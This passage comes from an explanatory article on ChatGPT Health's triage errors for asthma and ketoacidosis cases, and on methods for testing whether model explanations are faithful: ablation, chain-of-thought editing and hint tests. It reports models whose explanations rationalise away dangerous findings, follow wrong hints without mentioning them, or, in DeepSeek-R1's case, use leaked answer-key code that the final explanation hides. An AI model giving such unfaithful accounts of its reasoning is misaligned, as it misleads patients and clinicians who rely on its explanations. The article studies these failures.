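| Carbon dioxide in the blood 46 mmHg | None mentions it |
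| Oxygen saturation 93–94% | None mentions it |
| 22 breaths and 102 heartbeats a minute | None mentions them |

The two good signs are relevant, since a person who can't finish a sentence is in worse trouble, but they only show that the patient hasn't yet reached the most severe stage. The measurements are worrying. Peak flow, the fastest speed at which the patient can breathe out, is down to 62% of the patient's best, and the carbon dioxide level is a greater concern. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast and blow off carbon dioxide, so the level should be low. A reading of 46, just above the normal range, suggests that the patient is tiring and no longer moving enough air. Ramaswamy and colleagues take the raised carbon dioxide, reduced peak flow and low oxygen together as a sign of impending respiratory failure.

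A sound case for waiting would have to explain why these findings don't matter, and none of the five passages in the published supplement does. But these are excerpts, and at least one explanation did mention the carbon dioxide. In their reply to the peer reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues quote an asthma explanation, not among the five, that calls the raised level "an early sign you're not ventilating as well". It then adds that the "findings don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and relies on the full sentences and the accessory muscles.

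### The ketoacidosis explanations

The other patient is 23, has type 1 diabetes, and is thirsty, mildly nauseated and urinating a lot. The laboratory results include a blood glucose of 320 mg/dL, ketones of 2.8 mmol/L (normal is below 0.4) and a blood pH of 7.31 (normal is 7.35 to 7.45). Ramaswamy and colleagues state that the results meet the American Diabetes Association's criteria for ketoacidosis, though the ketones and pH are close to the cut-offs.

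The supplement quotes from all five of the answers that under-triaged this patient. One explanation correctly calls the pattern "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis". The reassuring signs cited in the five passages are the patient's alertness, ability to sip fluids, stable vital signs, and normal potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function). Several passages warn that ketoacidosis can get worse, and one advises going to the emergency department sooner if persistent vomiting develops. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers object that even mild ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency.

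Without the laboratory results, ChatGPT Health sent this patient to the emergency department all 16 times. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that normal values may lead the model to rate emergencies as less urgent than they are. The wording of the ketoacidosis explanations fits this idea, but the asthma results don't, because under-triage was slightly less common when the asthma patient supplied measurements. Across both emergencies, the effect of adding data was not statistically significant.

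### Did the system recognise the danger?

Two sources indicate that ChatGPT Health's explanations can contradict the urgency level they accompany. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the system often recognised dangerous findings in its explanations "yet still reassured the patient". Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that the system's medical reasoning does not always align with its advice.

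The quoted asthma passages can also be read as a coherent argument for the wrong level: the patient isn't in obvious respiratory failure, so this isn't an emergency, but the attack is persisting, so a doctor should see the patient soon. That reasoning does lead to C, but it wrongly treats asthma as an emergency only once breathing has visibly begun to fail, and it overlooks the measurements that show where the attack is heading.

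This second reading fits the asthma passages better. Even the explanation that mentions carbon dioxide gives a reason for discounting it, and the urgency level follows from that reason, even though the reason is bad. The researchers write that the model "rationalizes it away", which describes a poor argument more than a contradiction.

The ketoacidosis case is closer to a real contradiction, but only for some readers. The argument for going to hospital is that this is probably ketoacidosis and that ketoacidosis always needs emergency treatment. The explanation states only the first premise. A nurse would already know the second and see at once that C must be wrong, but a patient who doesn't know it would read "mild" and "reassuring" and conclude that C is right. So clinicians and patients can disagree about whether the same explanation is coherent, and anyone who grades coherence has to decide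 whose knowledge to assume.

The two readings have very different consequences for someone who relies on the explanation. If the text openly contradicts the level, a careful reader has a chance to catch the error, and software could flag any answer that names an emergency and then advises waiting. The people most at risk are then those who read only the letter.

If an explanation argues coherently for the wrong level of urgency, reading it carefully makes matters worse, because it gives the patient plausible reasons to stay at home. Software that compares the explanation with the urgency level will find nothing wrong. Someone has to check the patient's data for abnormal findings that the explanation doesn't address. An emergency nurse can do that in a minute, but most patients don't know that a carbon dioxide level of 46 is a warning sign during an asthma attack.

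*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* measured recognition of warning signs and urgency separately in three newer models, each of which gave 50 answers to high-risk respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recognised all the warning signs in 44 answers and under-triaged 4. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised them all in 39 and under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 recognised them all in 34 and under-triaged 11. The models that missed warning signs more often also under-triaged more often, which suggests that failing to recognise danger is a large part of the problem. However, the totals don't show how many of the under-triaged answers had listed every warning sign, so it is unclear how often a model recognised the danger but still understated the urgency.

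### Confidence scores and crisis banners

The confidence score is little help to a patient who doubts the level of urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that it averaged 79.3% on correct answers and 76.1% on wrong ones. This small gap seems to arise because some vignettes were easier than others. Among answers to the same vignette, confidence did not predict which were correct.

For patients with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health can also show a "Help is available" banner with a link to a crisis line. The researchers tested seven such scenarios, each with and without clinical data, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. For one patient who had thought about a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it added normal laboratory results, although the triage outcomes were the same. For another patient,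 who had not identified a method, it appeared in 23 of 32 answers.

Mount Sinai describes the banners as inverted relative to risk. In their reply to reviewers, the researchers more cautiously report no systematic relationship with severity, so "erratic" is probably a better word. Either way, a patient shouldn't take a missing banner as further evidence that it is safe to wait.

### When family or friends play down the symptoms

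Of the four details the researchers varied, only the remark from family or friends had a statistically significant effect, and only in borderline cases. Psychologists call this kind of influence anchoring. With the remark, 13.3% of the borderline answers (32 of 240) differed from the urgency level that ChatGPT Health gave to the reference version of the vignette, compared with 3.3% (8 of 240) without it.

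Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw percentages give a ratio of about 4.5. The larger number comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. Readers could easily mistake it for a twelvefold rise in shifts, but the actual rise was fourfold.

The practical harm in this test was limited. Of the 40 shifts between answers with and without the remark, just over half (21) were towards less urgent care. Only 3 of the 480 borderline answers fell below the least urgent level that the physicians accepted. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours, under-triage was lower with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Race had no significant effect either, but there were too few errors to rule out a substantial effect.

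Coherence is also least useful as a check in borderline cases. The physicians accepted either of two levels for these cases, so a system can write a sensible explanation for whichever one it gives. If a friend's remark moves the answer from D to C, the new explanation may fully support C.

### Is the forced letter to blame?

One peer reviewer suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer freely and sorting its replies into urgency levels afterwards, since real patients don't ask it to choose a lettered option. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the fixed format because it made the answers easy to score consistently, but acknowledged that it might hide the hedged advice a free reply would contain. They also argued that their tidy vignettes tested the system under the best conditions, so it was unlikely to perform better with real patients.

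Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed challenge in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera posted the first version in March 2026 under the bolder title "Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure". The researchers tested five models on 17 scenarios that language models had generated under a physician's direction. One condition copied the restrictions of the ChatGPT Health test. The other used messages written as a patient might write them and let the model reply freely, and two AI judges then assigned an urgency level to each reply. The researchers also ran an asthma case 25 times per model in each of two formats.

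| Model | Accuracy, exam-style prompt | Accuracy, patient-style message | Asthma sent to emergency, forced letter | Asthma sent to emergency, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5% | 71.2% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 72.4% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.5% | 66.8% | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 71.8% | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

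Overall accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%, but the improvement was much larger in the asthma case for three models, which usually or always under-triaged the patient when they had to choose a letter and were right every time when they answered in prose. If this held generally, patients would do better to trust what the system writes and ignore the letter.

The March experiments had already suggested that it might not hold. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the original symptoms-only asthma prompt from the ChatGPT Health study, it chose the emergency department in all 16 variants, even though it had to answer with a letter. When they removed that format from one of the variants, GPT-5.2 did not clearly recommend emergency care in any of four runs.

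Claude Opus 4.6 was unstable in a different way. On the original symptoms-only ketoacidosis prompt, it chose the emergency department in all 8 variants without the remark from family or friends, but in only 1 of the 8 with it. So anchoring can affect clear emergencies too, at least in this model.

The overall result reversed in the October 2026 version, for which Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 60 original vignettes through six models and a physician checked the patient-style rewrites.

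| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, free reply | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, one letter and no explanation | 84.4% | 21% |

Free replies were now the least accurate. Deleting only the answer instructions from the original prompt made almost no difference. The most accurate format was a natural message followed by a letter with no explanation, so the models evidently didn't need to explain themselves to choose the right level. Each emergency percentage comes from about 48 answers (four vignettes, six models and two runs), and the researchers rightly backed away from their earlier claim that the format was to blame rather than the models.

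The free-form replies were less alarming than the 50% under-triage rate suggests. Every reply counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no letter for same-day care, which falls between C (within 24 to 48 hours) and D (now), and the judges scored these replies as C. In 60% of the replies, the advice to go to the emergency department also depended on a check the patient was to make first, such as a blood glucose reading. Such an explanation supports different levels of urgency depending on what the patient finds, which a single letter can't express.

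Some of the dispute is about the reference levels. The clinician who audited the replies rated 20 of 23 as safe, but on 15 contested answers, the clinician's own choice of level fell within the official range less than half the time. The auditor also disputed the emergency label for asthma, which accounts for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies in the ChatGPT Health study. The original three physicians agreed closely, but they all co-wrote the study and used the same guidelines, so other doctors might not agree with them as often. Still, the audit is one clinician's opinion on a small sample, and in the version of the asthma case with clinical data, the raised carbon dioxide makes waiting a day or two hard to defend.

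Clearer instructions helped some models. The researchers tried a longer prompt that asked for a rationale and told the model to distinguish how serious a condition is from how soon it needs care, which the ketoacidosis explanations seem to confuse. With this prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant got 90.0% of the vignettes right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 66.7%. Turning on extended reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 86.7% to 81.7%, although with one run per vignette this is a difference of three answers.

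The replication is a limited defence of ChatGPT Health because it tested general models through a programming interface, not the consumer product. The models also generated a new answer for each format, so the results can't show whether a model gave different advice or the judges scored similar advice differently. Fraile Navarro and other researchers have since looked inside the models for the source of the format effect.

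### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a verdict on a single message.

This is a fair criticism of the test, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues make it of their own work. They call for a test in which the model can ask questions and get scripted answers before anyone scores its advice. Such a test might well improve the results for the asthma patient who reported only symptoms, because that patient could reply with a peak flow reading. It would improve them less for the patient whose first message already included the peak flow, the oxygen saturation and the carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health had those numbers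 and still chose C in 13 of 16 answers.

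## Do the findings an explanation cites actually drive the recommendation?

The two reassuring signs that ChatGPT Health kept citing for the asthma patient may have led the model to its answer, or the model may have reached the answer another way and cited the signs because they supported it. An experimenter can test this by deleting the signs from the patient's message and seeing whether the advice changes.

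### Removing one finding at a time

Researchers call this an ablation test. It goes as follows:

1. Give the model the case, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. List the findings that the explanation cites.
3. Delete one of them from the case and leave everything else alone.
4. Run the model again and note whether the answer changes.
5. Put the finding back, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next one.

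Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, turn the outcome into a Causal Faithfulness Score, the share of cited findings whose removal changes the answer:

CFS = |{c ∈ C : A(q \ c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here *q* is the case, *C* is the set of cited findings, A(q) is the model's original answer, and A(q \ c) is its answer after the experimenter deletes finding *c*. The vertical bars mean "the number of". If an explanation cites four findings and only one deletion changes the answer, the score is 1/4, or 25%.

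Even with a score of 100%, a recommendation may be influenced by something the explanation never mentions, like the wife's remark in the invented chest-pain case. Hint tests check for such influences by adding a cue to the prompt and seeing whether the explanation mentions it.

Deletion also works only for information stated in the case. To test whether an inference such as "this could be acute coronary syndrome" matters, the experimenter has to edit the chain of thought.

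### Cutting and corrupting the chain of thought

Tests of that kind go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). One test cuts the chain of thought short after each sentence and prompts the model to answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrites one sentence to make it wrong, and the original model continues from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the missing or corrupted part.

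The researchers tested this on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chain of reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. On the easiest science questions the model scored 96% with or without the chain, while on algebra the chain raised its score from 28% to 43%. The model seems to have relied on the chain mostly for problems it couldn't solve without it, although on a set of logic puzzles the chain often changed the answer and hardly improved the score.

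Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight sets, writing a chain of reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. If this holds in medicine, a strong model's written reasoning may have the least effect on its answer in the triage cases it handles best.

Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of the model's real reasoning to compare with its written chain of thought. They also point out that a reason composed after the fact can still be accurate. So these tests measure whether an answer depends on that text, which is related to faithfulness but not the same.

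### Results on medical questions

Three studies from 2026 applied ablation or chain editing to medicine. They used exam-style or research questions with fixed answer options, and none of the questions called for a triage level.

Afolabi and colleagues, whose physicians found almost no invented facts in chatbot answers, ran a separate experiment on 100 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and had to attach an exact quotation from the question to each one. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and ran the model again. This changed the answer for about 10% of steps with ChatGPT-5, 11% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12% with Claude 4.1 Opus.

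Bolla and colleagues tested six models, most of them open models such as Google's MedGemma, on 150 MedQA questions. They asked each model for three to five key clinical concepts, then deleted each concept from the question in turn. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts, with model averages from 13% (MiniMax-M2.5) to 33% (a version of DeepSeek-R1). The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was incorrect. The researchers call this a "correctness paradox" and suspect that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then justify them in clinical language.

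Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed findings instead of deleting them. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. Some edits swapped the patient's age or sex, some turned "reports" into "does not report", and some reversed a word for severity, such as "mild". In one example, they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still answered acetazolamide, and its chain of thought still discussed the acute form.

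For each edit, the researchers recorded whether the new chain mentioned the change and whether the answer changed:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The researchers call the 72.9% the Chain-Decoupling Rate. It covers 10,615 edits on only the 11 open models, because they hadn't stored the chains of the other three (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5). The rate varied from 26% for Meditron-7B to 96% for BioMistral-7B. BioMistral is one of two models whose chains averaged only about 21 words, which leaves little room to mention an edit. When a language model judged whether the chain had used the edit, the overall rate was similar, at 74.3%.

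Xu and colleagues also cut, reordered and altered the chains themselves, much as Lanham and colleagues had done. The median effect on accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, which Xu and colleagues take as further evidence that the chains don't produce the answers.

Accuracy can hide changes in the answers, though, because it stays level if about as many go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In the results in the paper's appendix, Qwen2.5-14B changed its answer after 17% of the cuts, compared with 1% of the times that the researchers inserted a neutral sentence. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 30% and 15%. The models could also compensate for a cut, since they had the full question and continued the chain from that point before answering. The written steps evidently had some influence on these models, though less than a reader would assume.

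### When any one finding is enough

All the low percentages could occur even if the models do use the findings they cite. A model may use several findings, each enough by itself to support the recommendation, so that deleting any one of them makes no difference.

Triage rules routinely produce this situation. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave their models a version of the ESI in which an adult who would otherwise be level 3 moves up to level 2 if the heart rate is above 100, the breathing rate is above 20, or the oxygen saturation is below 92%.

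Suppose a 40-year-old woman has had a cough and a fever for three days. She is alert and comfortable and needs blood tests and a chest X-ray, which makes her level 3 so far. But her heart rate is 118, her breathing rate is 26 and her oxygen saturation is 90%. A model that applies the rule exactly assigns level 2, and its explanation cites all three measurements.

If an experimenter deletes only the heart rate, the level doesn't change, because the breathing rate and the oxygen saturation each still require level 2. Deleting only the breathing rate or only the oxygen saturation doesn't change it either. The explanation therefore gets a Causal Faithfulness Score of 0 out of 3, even though it is entirely true.

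Another model might assign level 2 to anyone with a fever and ignore the other vital signs, yet still write the same explanation because it has learned what triage notes look like.

| Deleted from the note | Model that applies the rule | Model that reacts only to fever |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Heart rate | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Breathing rate | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | Level 2 | Level 2 |
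| All three | Level 3 | Level 2 |

Deleting one measurement at a time gives both models a score of zero, but deleting all three together distinguishes the honest explanation from the false one. In the notation above, the experimenter checks whether A(q \ C) differs from A(q), where q \ C is q with every member of *C* removed.

The experimenter can then put the measurements back one at a time. If the heart rate alone restores level 2, it was sufficient, and likewise for the other two. This takes four extra runs for three findings. Testing every combination soon takes many more runs, because *n* findings have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 31 for an explanation that cites five.

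Even with this repair, a model that checks the heart rate first and stops as soon as it finds an abnormal value would give the same results in every run as a model that weighs all three findings. Telling the two apart would require examining the model's internal activity, for example with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from that activity.

The problem also appears in an example prompt from the appendix by Afolabi and colleagues, which describes a six-month-old boy with "recurrent bacterial infections". They redacted those three words but left the next sentence, which said that he had been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections", so the model still had the information. They acknowledge, as do Bolla and colleagues, that deleting one item at a time can miss real influences, and both groups recommend deleting several together.

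Exam questions probably make this problem worse, because their writers usually include several clues to the same diagnosis. Real emergencies can also involve several clues at once. A patient in septic shock, for example, tends to have a fast pulse, fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Deleting one finding at a time would therefore tend to give the lowest scores to explanations about the most obviously sick patients, because those patients have the most findings that support the model's answer.

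### Joint removal on patient records

Deleting everything an explanation cites can leave so little of the case that any model would change its answer. A sound test therefore needs a comparison in which the experimenter deletes the same amount of uncited material.

In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with a small language model they had trained to use measurements taken over time to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Before it gives the risk, the model writes one rationale for survival and another for death. For 1,000 patients, the researchers took the rationale for the outcome the model had predicted, erased the measurements cited in a growing share of its sentences, and ran the model again. In the comparison runs, they erased the same number of measurements at random.

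Erasing measurements at random barely changed the predictions. Erasing the cited measurements moved them steadily further from the originals. Once all the cited measurements were gone, agreement with the originals was worse than chance, because the erasure had removed the evidence for one outcome but not the other.

The rationales also changed with the evidence. The researchers erased the measurements behind half of the sentences, and a GPT-5.1 judge compared the old and new rationales, scoring each original sentence from 1 (still present) to 5 (gone). Sentences whose evidence had been erased averaged 4.63, and the others averaged 1.86.

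Explanations can cite evidence that a model's output depends on, and removing that evidence all at once can show this. The result doesn't transfer directly to chatbots, since Jang and colleagues trained their model specifically to argue from the record before giving a risk. Random erasure is also a fairly easy comparison to beat. A measurement picked at random is often one of many similar readings, while a rationale tends to cite the medically important ones, and a model might depend on those even if its rationale didn't cite them. Erasing important measurements that the rationale leaves out would be a harder test.

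### Answers that change anyway

Redundancy makes the scores too low, but random variation also inflates them, because some answers would change between repeat runs even if nothing were deleted.

This could account for much of the pattern Bolla and colleagues found. They also asked each model every unedited question ten times, and on average about 12% of the answers differed from the model's usual one. If the deletion runs varied as much, around half of the 23.3% could be noise, which they don't report subtracting.

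Random variation in a model's answers would also produce a correctness paradox, even if the model took no shortcuts. Models tend to be wrong on questions they answer inconsistently, and on those questions any deletion, even an irrelevant one, is likely to change the answer. The data fit this account well. Where MedGemma's answers varied most between repeat runs, 90% of deletions changed the answer, compared with only about 4% where MiniMax's varied least. Redundancy would add to the effect, because an easy question often has several clues that each give away the answer, so the others remain when one is deleted. The gap between 0.212 and 0.398 therefore doesn't show that explanations of wrong answers are more faithful.

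A related problem affects the most surprising claim by Afolabi and colleagues, that removing the cited evidence helped more often than it hurt. They base this on a damage rate, the share of redactions that turned a right answer wrong, and a rescue rate, the share that turned a wrong answer right. The rescue rate was higher for all three models. If true, the claim would be strong evidence that the models weren't using the cited findings properly.

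However, the two rates have very different denominators. The models got most questions right, so the rescue rates are based on only 8 wrong answers for ChatGPT-5, 11 for Gemini and 14 for Claude. The table combines the published rates with the number of right and wrong answers to show the overall results.

| Model | Damage rate | Rescue rate | Right to wrong, per 100 redactions | Wrong to right, per 100 redactions |
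|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 5% | 31% | about 5 | about 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 22% | about 8 | about 2 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 11% | 14% | about 9 | about 2 |

With every model, redaction caused more errors than it corrected, and average accuracy fell by two to eight percentage points. The difference between errors caused and errors corrected was statistically significant only for ChatGPT-5.

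Even that difference may be partly due to chance. If a model picks the right option on a hard question half the time, a wrong first answer has a 50% chance of being "rescued" on the next run, even if nobody redacts anything. On an easy question that the model gets right 99% of the time, a right first answer has a 1% chance of being "damaged". Rescue rates will therefore tend to exceed damage rates whenever answers vary between runs, whatever the experimenter removes.

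Xu and colleagues avoided random variation by always taking the model's most probable next token, but trivial edits still changed the answers. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that the patient drinks three cups of coffee a day, changed 17% to 34% of answers for eight of the nine models in the main group. Reversing the severity of a symptom changed 4% to 14%. The two ranges can't establish that coffee matters more than severity, because few questions contain a word for severity and the tests therefore used different sets of questions. But since irrelevant sentences can change answers, a changed answer is weak evidence that a particular finding mattered.

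To test whether a cited finding drives the recommendation, researchers need to run the unedited case many times, run each edited version equally often, and also test versions with irrelevant text of similar length deleted. They can then measure how much more often the answer changes when the cited finding is missing than in the other runs. Triage needs this precaution as much as exams do, because answers varied so much between repeat runs in the German study by Benning and colleagues.

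### Edits that miss their target

An ablation test also works only if the experimenter removes the right thing. In the example Bolla and colleagues use to explain their score, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart vessel. GPT-4o mini answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone. It cited five concepts, including DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause all of these problems, and hypoparathyroidism, the hormone deficiency.

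The case mentions neither of these. The model inferred both, so the researchers had nothing to delete. Yet the example counts both as "genuinely causal", meaning the answer changed when the researchers tried to remove them. They may have deleted the features that suggest DiGeorge syndrome, which would test those features instead of the two concepts, or the answer may have changed by chance. Without these two concepts, the score in the example falls from 3 out of 5 to 1 out of 3. The paper doesn't report how many of the cited concepts in the full study were absent from the questions.

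The study by Afolabi and colleagues prevents this mistake by using exact quotations, since a model can quote only what is in the text. However, this means their test does not assess inferences.

Xu and colleagues' study has a different problem, which is that its edits rarely required a new answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edits, and the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them. In nearly all cases, then, a model could reasonably keep its answer, and its only possible fault was not mentioning the change in its reasoning.

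The researchers argue that a faithful chain should reflect a clinical change even if the answer stays the same. This is reasonable when an edit changes "acute" to "chronic" and the chain still describes the acute illness, but much less so when an edit changes the patient's age in a question that doesn't depend on age. A doctor explaining how to splint a broken finger wouldn't normally mention whether the patient is 45 or 75. Judging by how often each kind of edit could be applied, well over half of the edits behind the 72.9% changed only age or sex.

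Some of the edits also produced odd patients. One clinician rated 55% of the sample as clearly valid and the other only 37%, with most of the rest borderline. The 72.9% therefore includes both chains that omitted something important and chains that reasonably omitted something trivial, and the study doesn't show how many there were of each. Xu and colleagues chose the word "decorative" because it is weaker than "unfaithful". A decorative chain doesn't drive the answer, but it may still correctly describe the grounds for the answer and help a reader check it.

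A triage version of the test could avoid the problem by using only edits that clinicians agree should change the triage level. For example, if an edit lowers the oxygen saturation in a note from 97% to 88%, it would be unreasonable for a model neither to mention the change nor to assign a more urgent level.

### From exam questions to triage levels

The methods carry over to triage, as does the warning that a model can cite a finding its answer didn't depend on. The percentages don't, because they depend on the models tested, many of them small or since replaced, and on how many clues the question writers supplied. Bolla and colleagues found that deleting a symptom changed the answer 19.2% of the time, less often than deleting any other type of concept they compared. That result is worth following up in triage, where explanations consist largely of symptoms. Symptoms tend to come in groups,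 though, so the rate may be low because the remaining symptoms pointed to the same answer.

Triage levels are coarse, so they can hide the effect of removing a finding. Deleting the arm pain from a chest-pain note might lower the probability of level 2 from 95% to 60%. The model would still usually answer "2", so a test that checks only whether the level changed would usually miss the effect. Researchers with access to the model's token probabilities can measure the shift directly.

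Srirag and colleagues come closest to an ablation test on triage itself. They had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, assign ESI levels at five points during conversations between a nurse and a patient. They deleted parts of 425 simulated conversations and used weighted kappa to measure how well the models' levels agreed with the correct ones. Deleting the first four turns, in which the patient says what is wrong, shifted kappa by between 0.02 and 0.21 at that point, and the shift persisted at later points. Deleting turns from the next part of the conversation, which includes history and vital signs, barely changed kappa.

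The models could find the later evidence when asked. In the most urgent simulated cases, Claude and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs in the later turns. Yet more conversation generally didn't bring the models closer to the right triage level. On 50 of the conversations, the models could choose when to commit to a level. The best model reached a kappa of 0.295, while three clinicians scored around 0.9.

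This combination is worrying because a model that can list the warning signs can cite them in a convincing explanation, even if the patient's opening complaint largely determined the triage level.

The later turns did have an effect in the four open models, where the average probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on. Kappa can miss such an effect because it measures overall agreement, which can stay the same even when individual levels change.

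The models in this study returned only a number, so Srirag and colleagues couldn't compare the influences they found with any stated reasons. To make that comparison, an experimenter could also ask the models for a reason and select the conversations where that reason cites a vital sign mentioned late. They could then delete every mention of the vital sign from those conversations and compare the effect on the number with the effect of deleting the opening complaint.

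## Do explanations leave out things that changed the recommendation?

Ablation tests can easily miss an influence that the explanation leaves out, such as the wife's remark in the invented chest-pain case. Researchers use hint tests to look for these omissions.

### Hint tests

In a hint test, the experimenter asks a model a question, then asks it again with an added cue that points to a different answer. In triage, the cue might be a note that the patient's family doctor suspects a pulled muscle. The follow rate is how often the model switches to the answer the cue suggests. The mention rate is the share of those switches in which the model's explanation mentions the cue.

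The two have to be read together, because the share of cases with an unreported influence is

follow rate × (1 − mention rate)

If a model follows 80% of cues and its explanations mention 90% of those it follows, an influence goes unreported in 8% of cases. The figure is lower, at 5%, for a model that follows only 5% of cues and whose explanations never mention them, even though its mention rate looks far worse.

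Both rates are easy to get wrong. Answers vary between runs, so a model will sometimes give the suggested answer by chance. An explanation can also mention a cue without giving it as a reason, for instance by noting the family doctor's opinion and then dismissing it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues brought the method to wide attention in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always the same letter. The models' explanations tended to justify the resulting answers without mentioning the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, extended the test to models that reason at length before answering. The researchers used six kinds of cue, from a user's opinion to computer code that seemed to leak the answer key, and corrected for changes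 of answer that would have happened by chance. The models often used a cue without mentioning it in their chain of thought.

### Wrong hints on medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues added a hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", to the same 100 exam questions they had used for ablation, and compared the models' answers with and without it. The models chose the hinted option 99% to 100% of the time when the hint was right, and still usually chose it when the hint was wrong.

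| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

Afolabi and colleagues calculated Claude's 51% as a share of all explanations, including those in which the model rejected the hint. This means that between 29 and 49 of the 80 answers that followed the wrong hint came with an explanation that didn't mention it. The true number may be lower, because the researchers counted mentions with a keyword search, which can miss indirect wording. Claude was relatively open about the hints, but it followed wrong ones slightly more often than ChatGPT did.

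The hint was very blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat it as information from the person asking, who already knows about it and doesn't need to read about it in the explanation. In a hospital, though, a family doctor may write the referral letter and a triage nurse may read the explanation. The nurse would want to know if the doctor's opinion determined the triage level.

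A subtler cue had almost no effect. Afolabi and colleagues gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, then asked a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B 1% to 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but leaving out a cue counts against an explanation only if the cue changed the answer.

### Newer models and summarised reasoning

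In reports on several of its 2025 models, Anthropic wrote that hint tests had become uninformative because the models rarely used the hints any more. A 2026 replication with thirty models from several companies found that all of them still followed some wrong hints. Newer Claude models did so less often than the ones Chen and colleagues had tested, but much more often than Anthropic's reports suggested. The GPT-5.6 models had some of the highest follow rates and rarely mentioned the hints they followed, although the older GPT-5 had mentioned them fairly often. The questions covered general knowledge and graduate-level science, so the rates don't carry over to triage, but the results give no reason to assume that newer models disclose more of what influenced their answers.

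Some hints had much more effect than others. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a user's mistaken opinion had almost no effect, while code that seemed to leak the answer had a large one. All thirty models also mentioned hints more often when the hints were wrong than when they were right, with a median gap of about 21 percentage points. In medicine, a hint such as the family doctor's letter is usually right, so a test that uses only wrong hints may overstate how often explanations would mention hints in ordinary use.

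For the GPT and Gemini models and the latest Claude models, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, the full reasoning may not have mentioned it either, or the hint may have been lost when the reasoning was summarized.

The final explanation from DeepSeek-R1, an older model that shows its full working, can leave out important parts of that working. One question concerned an 87-year-old woman with diabetic ketoacidosis who understood her situation and refused insulin. In its working, R1 repeatedly concluded that she was entitled to refuse. It also referred several times to code in the prompt that marked a different answer, asking a court to appoint a guardian, as correct. R1 then gave that answer. Its final explanation cited due process and possible subtle cognitive problems but did not mention the code. A doctor who read only this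 explanation would take it for an overcautious ethical argument.

### A ZIP code that changed the advice

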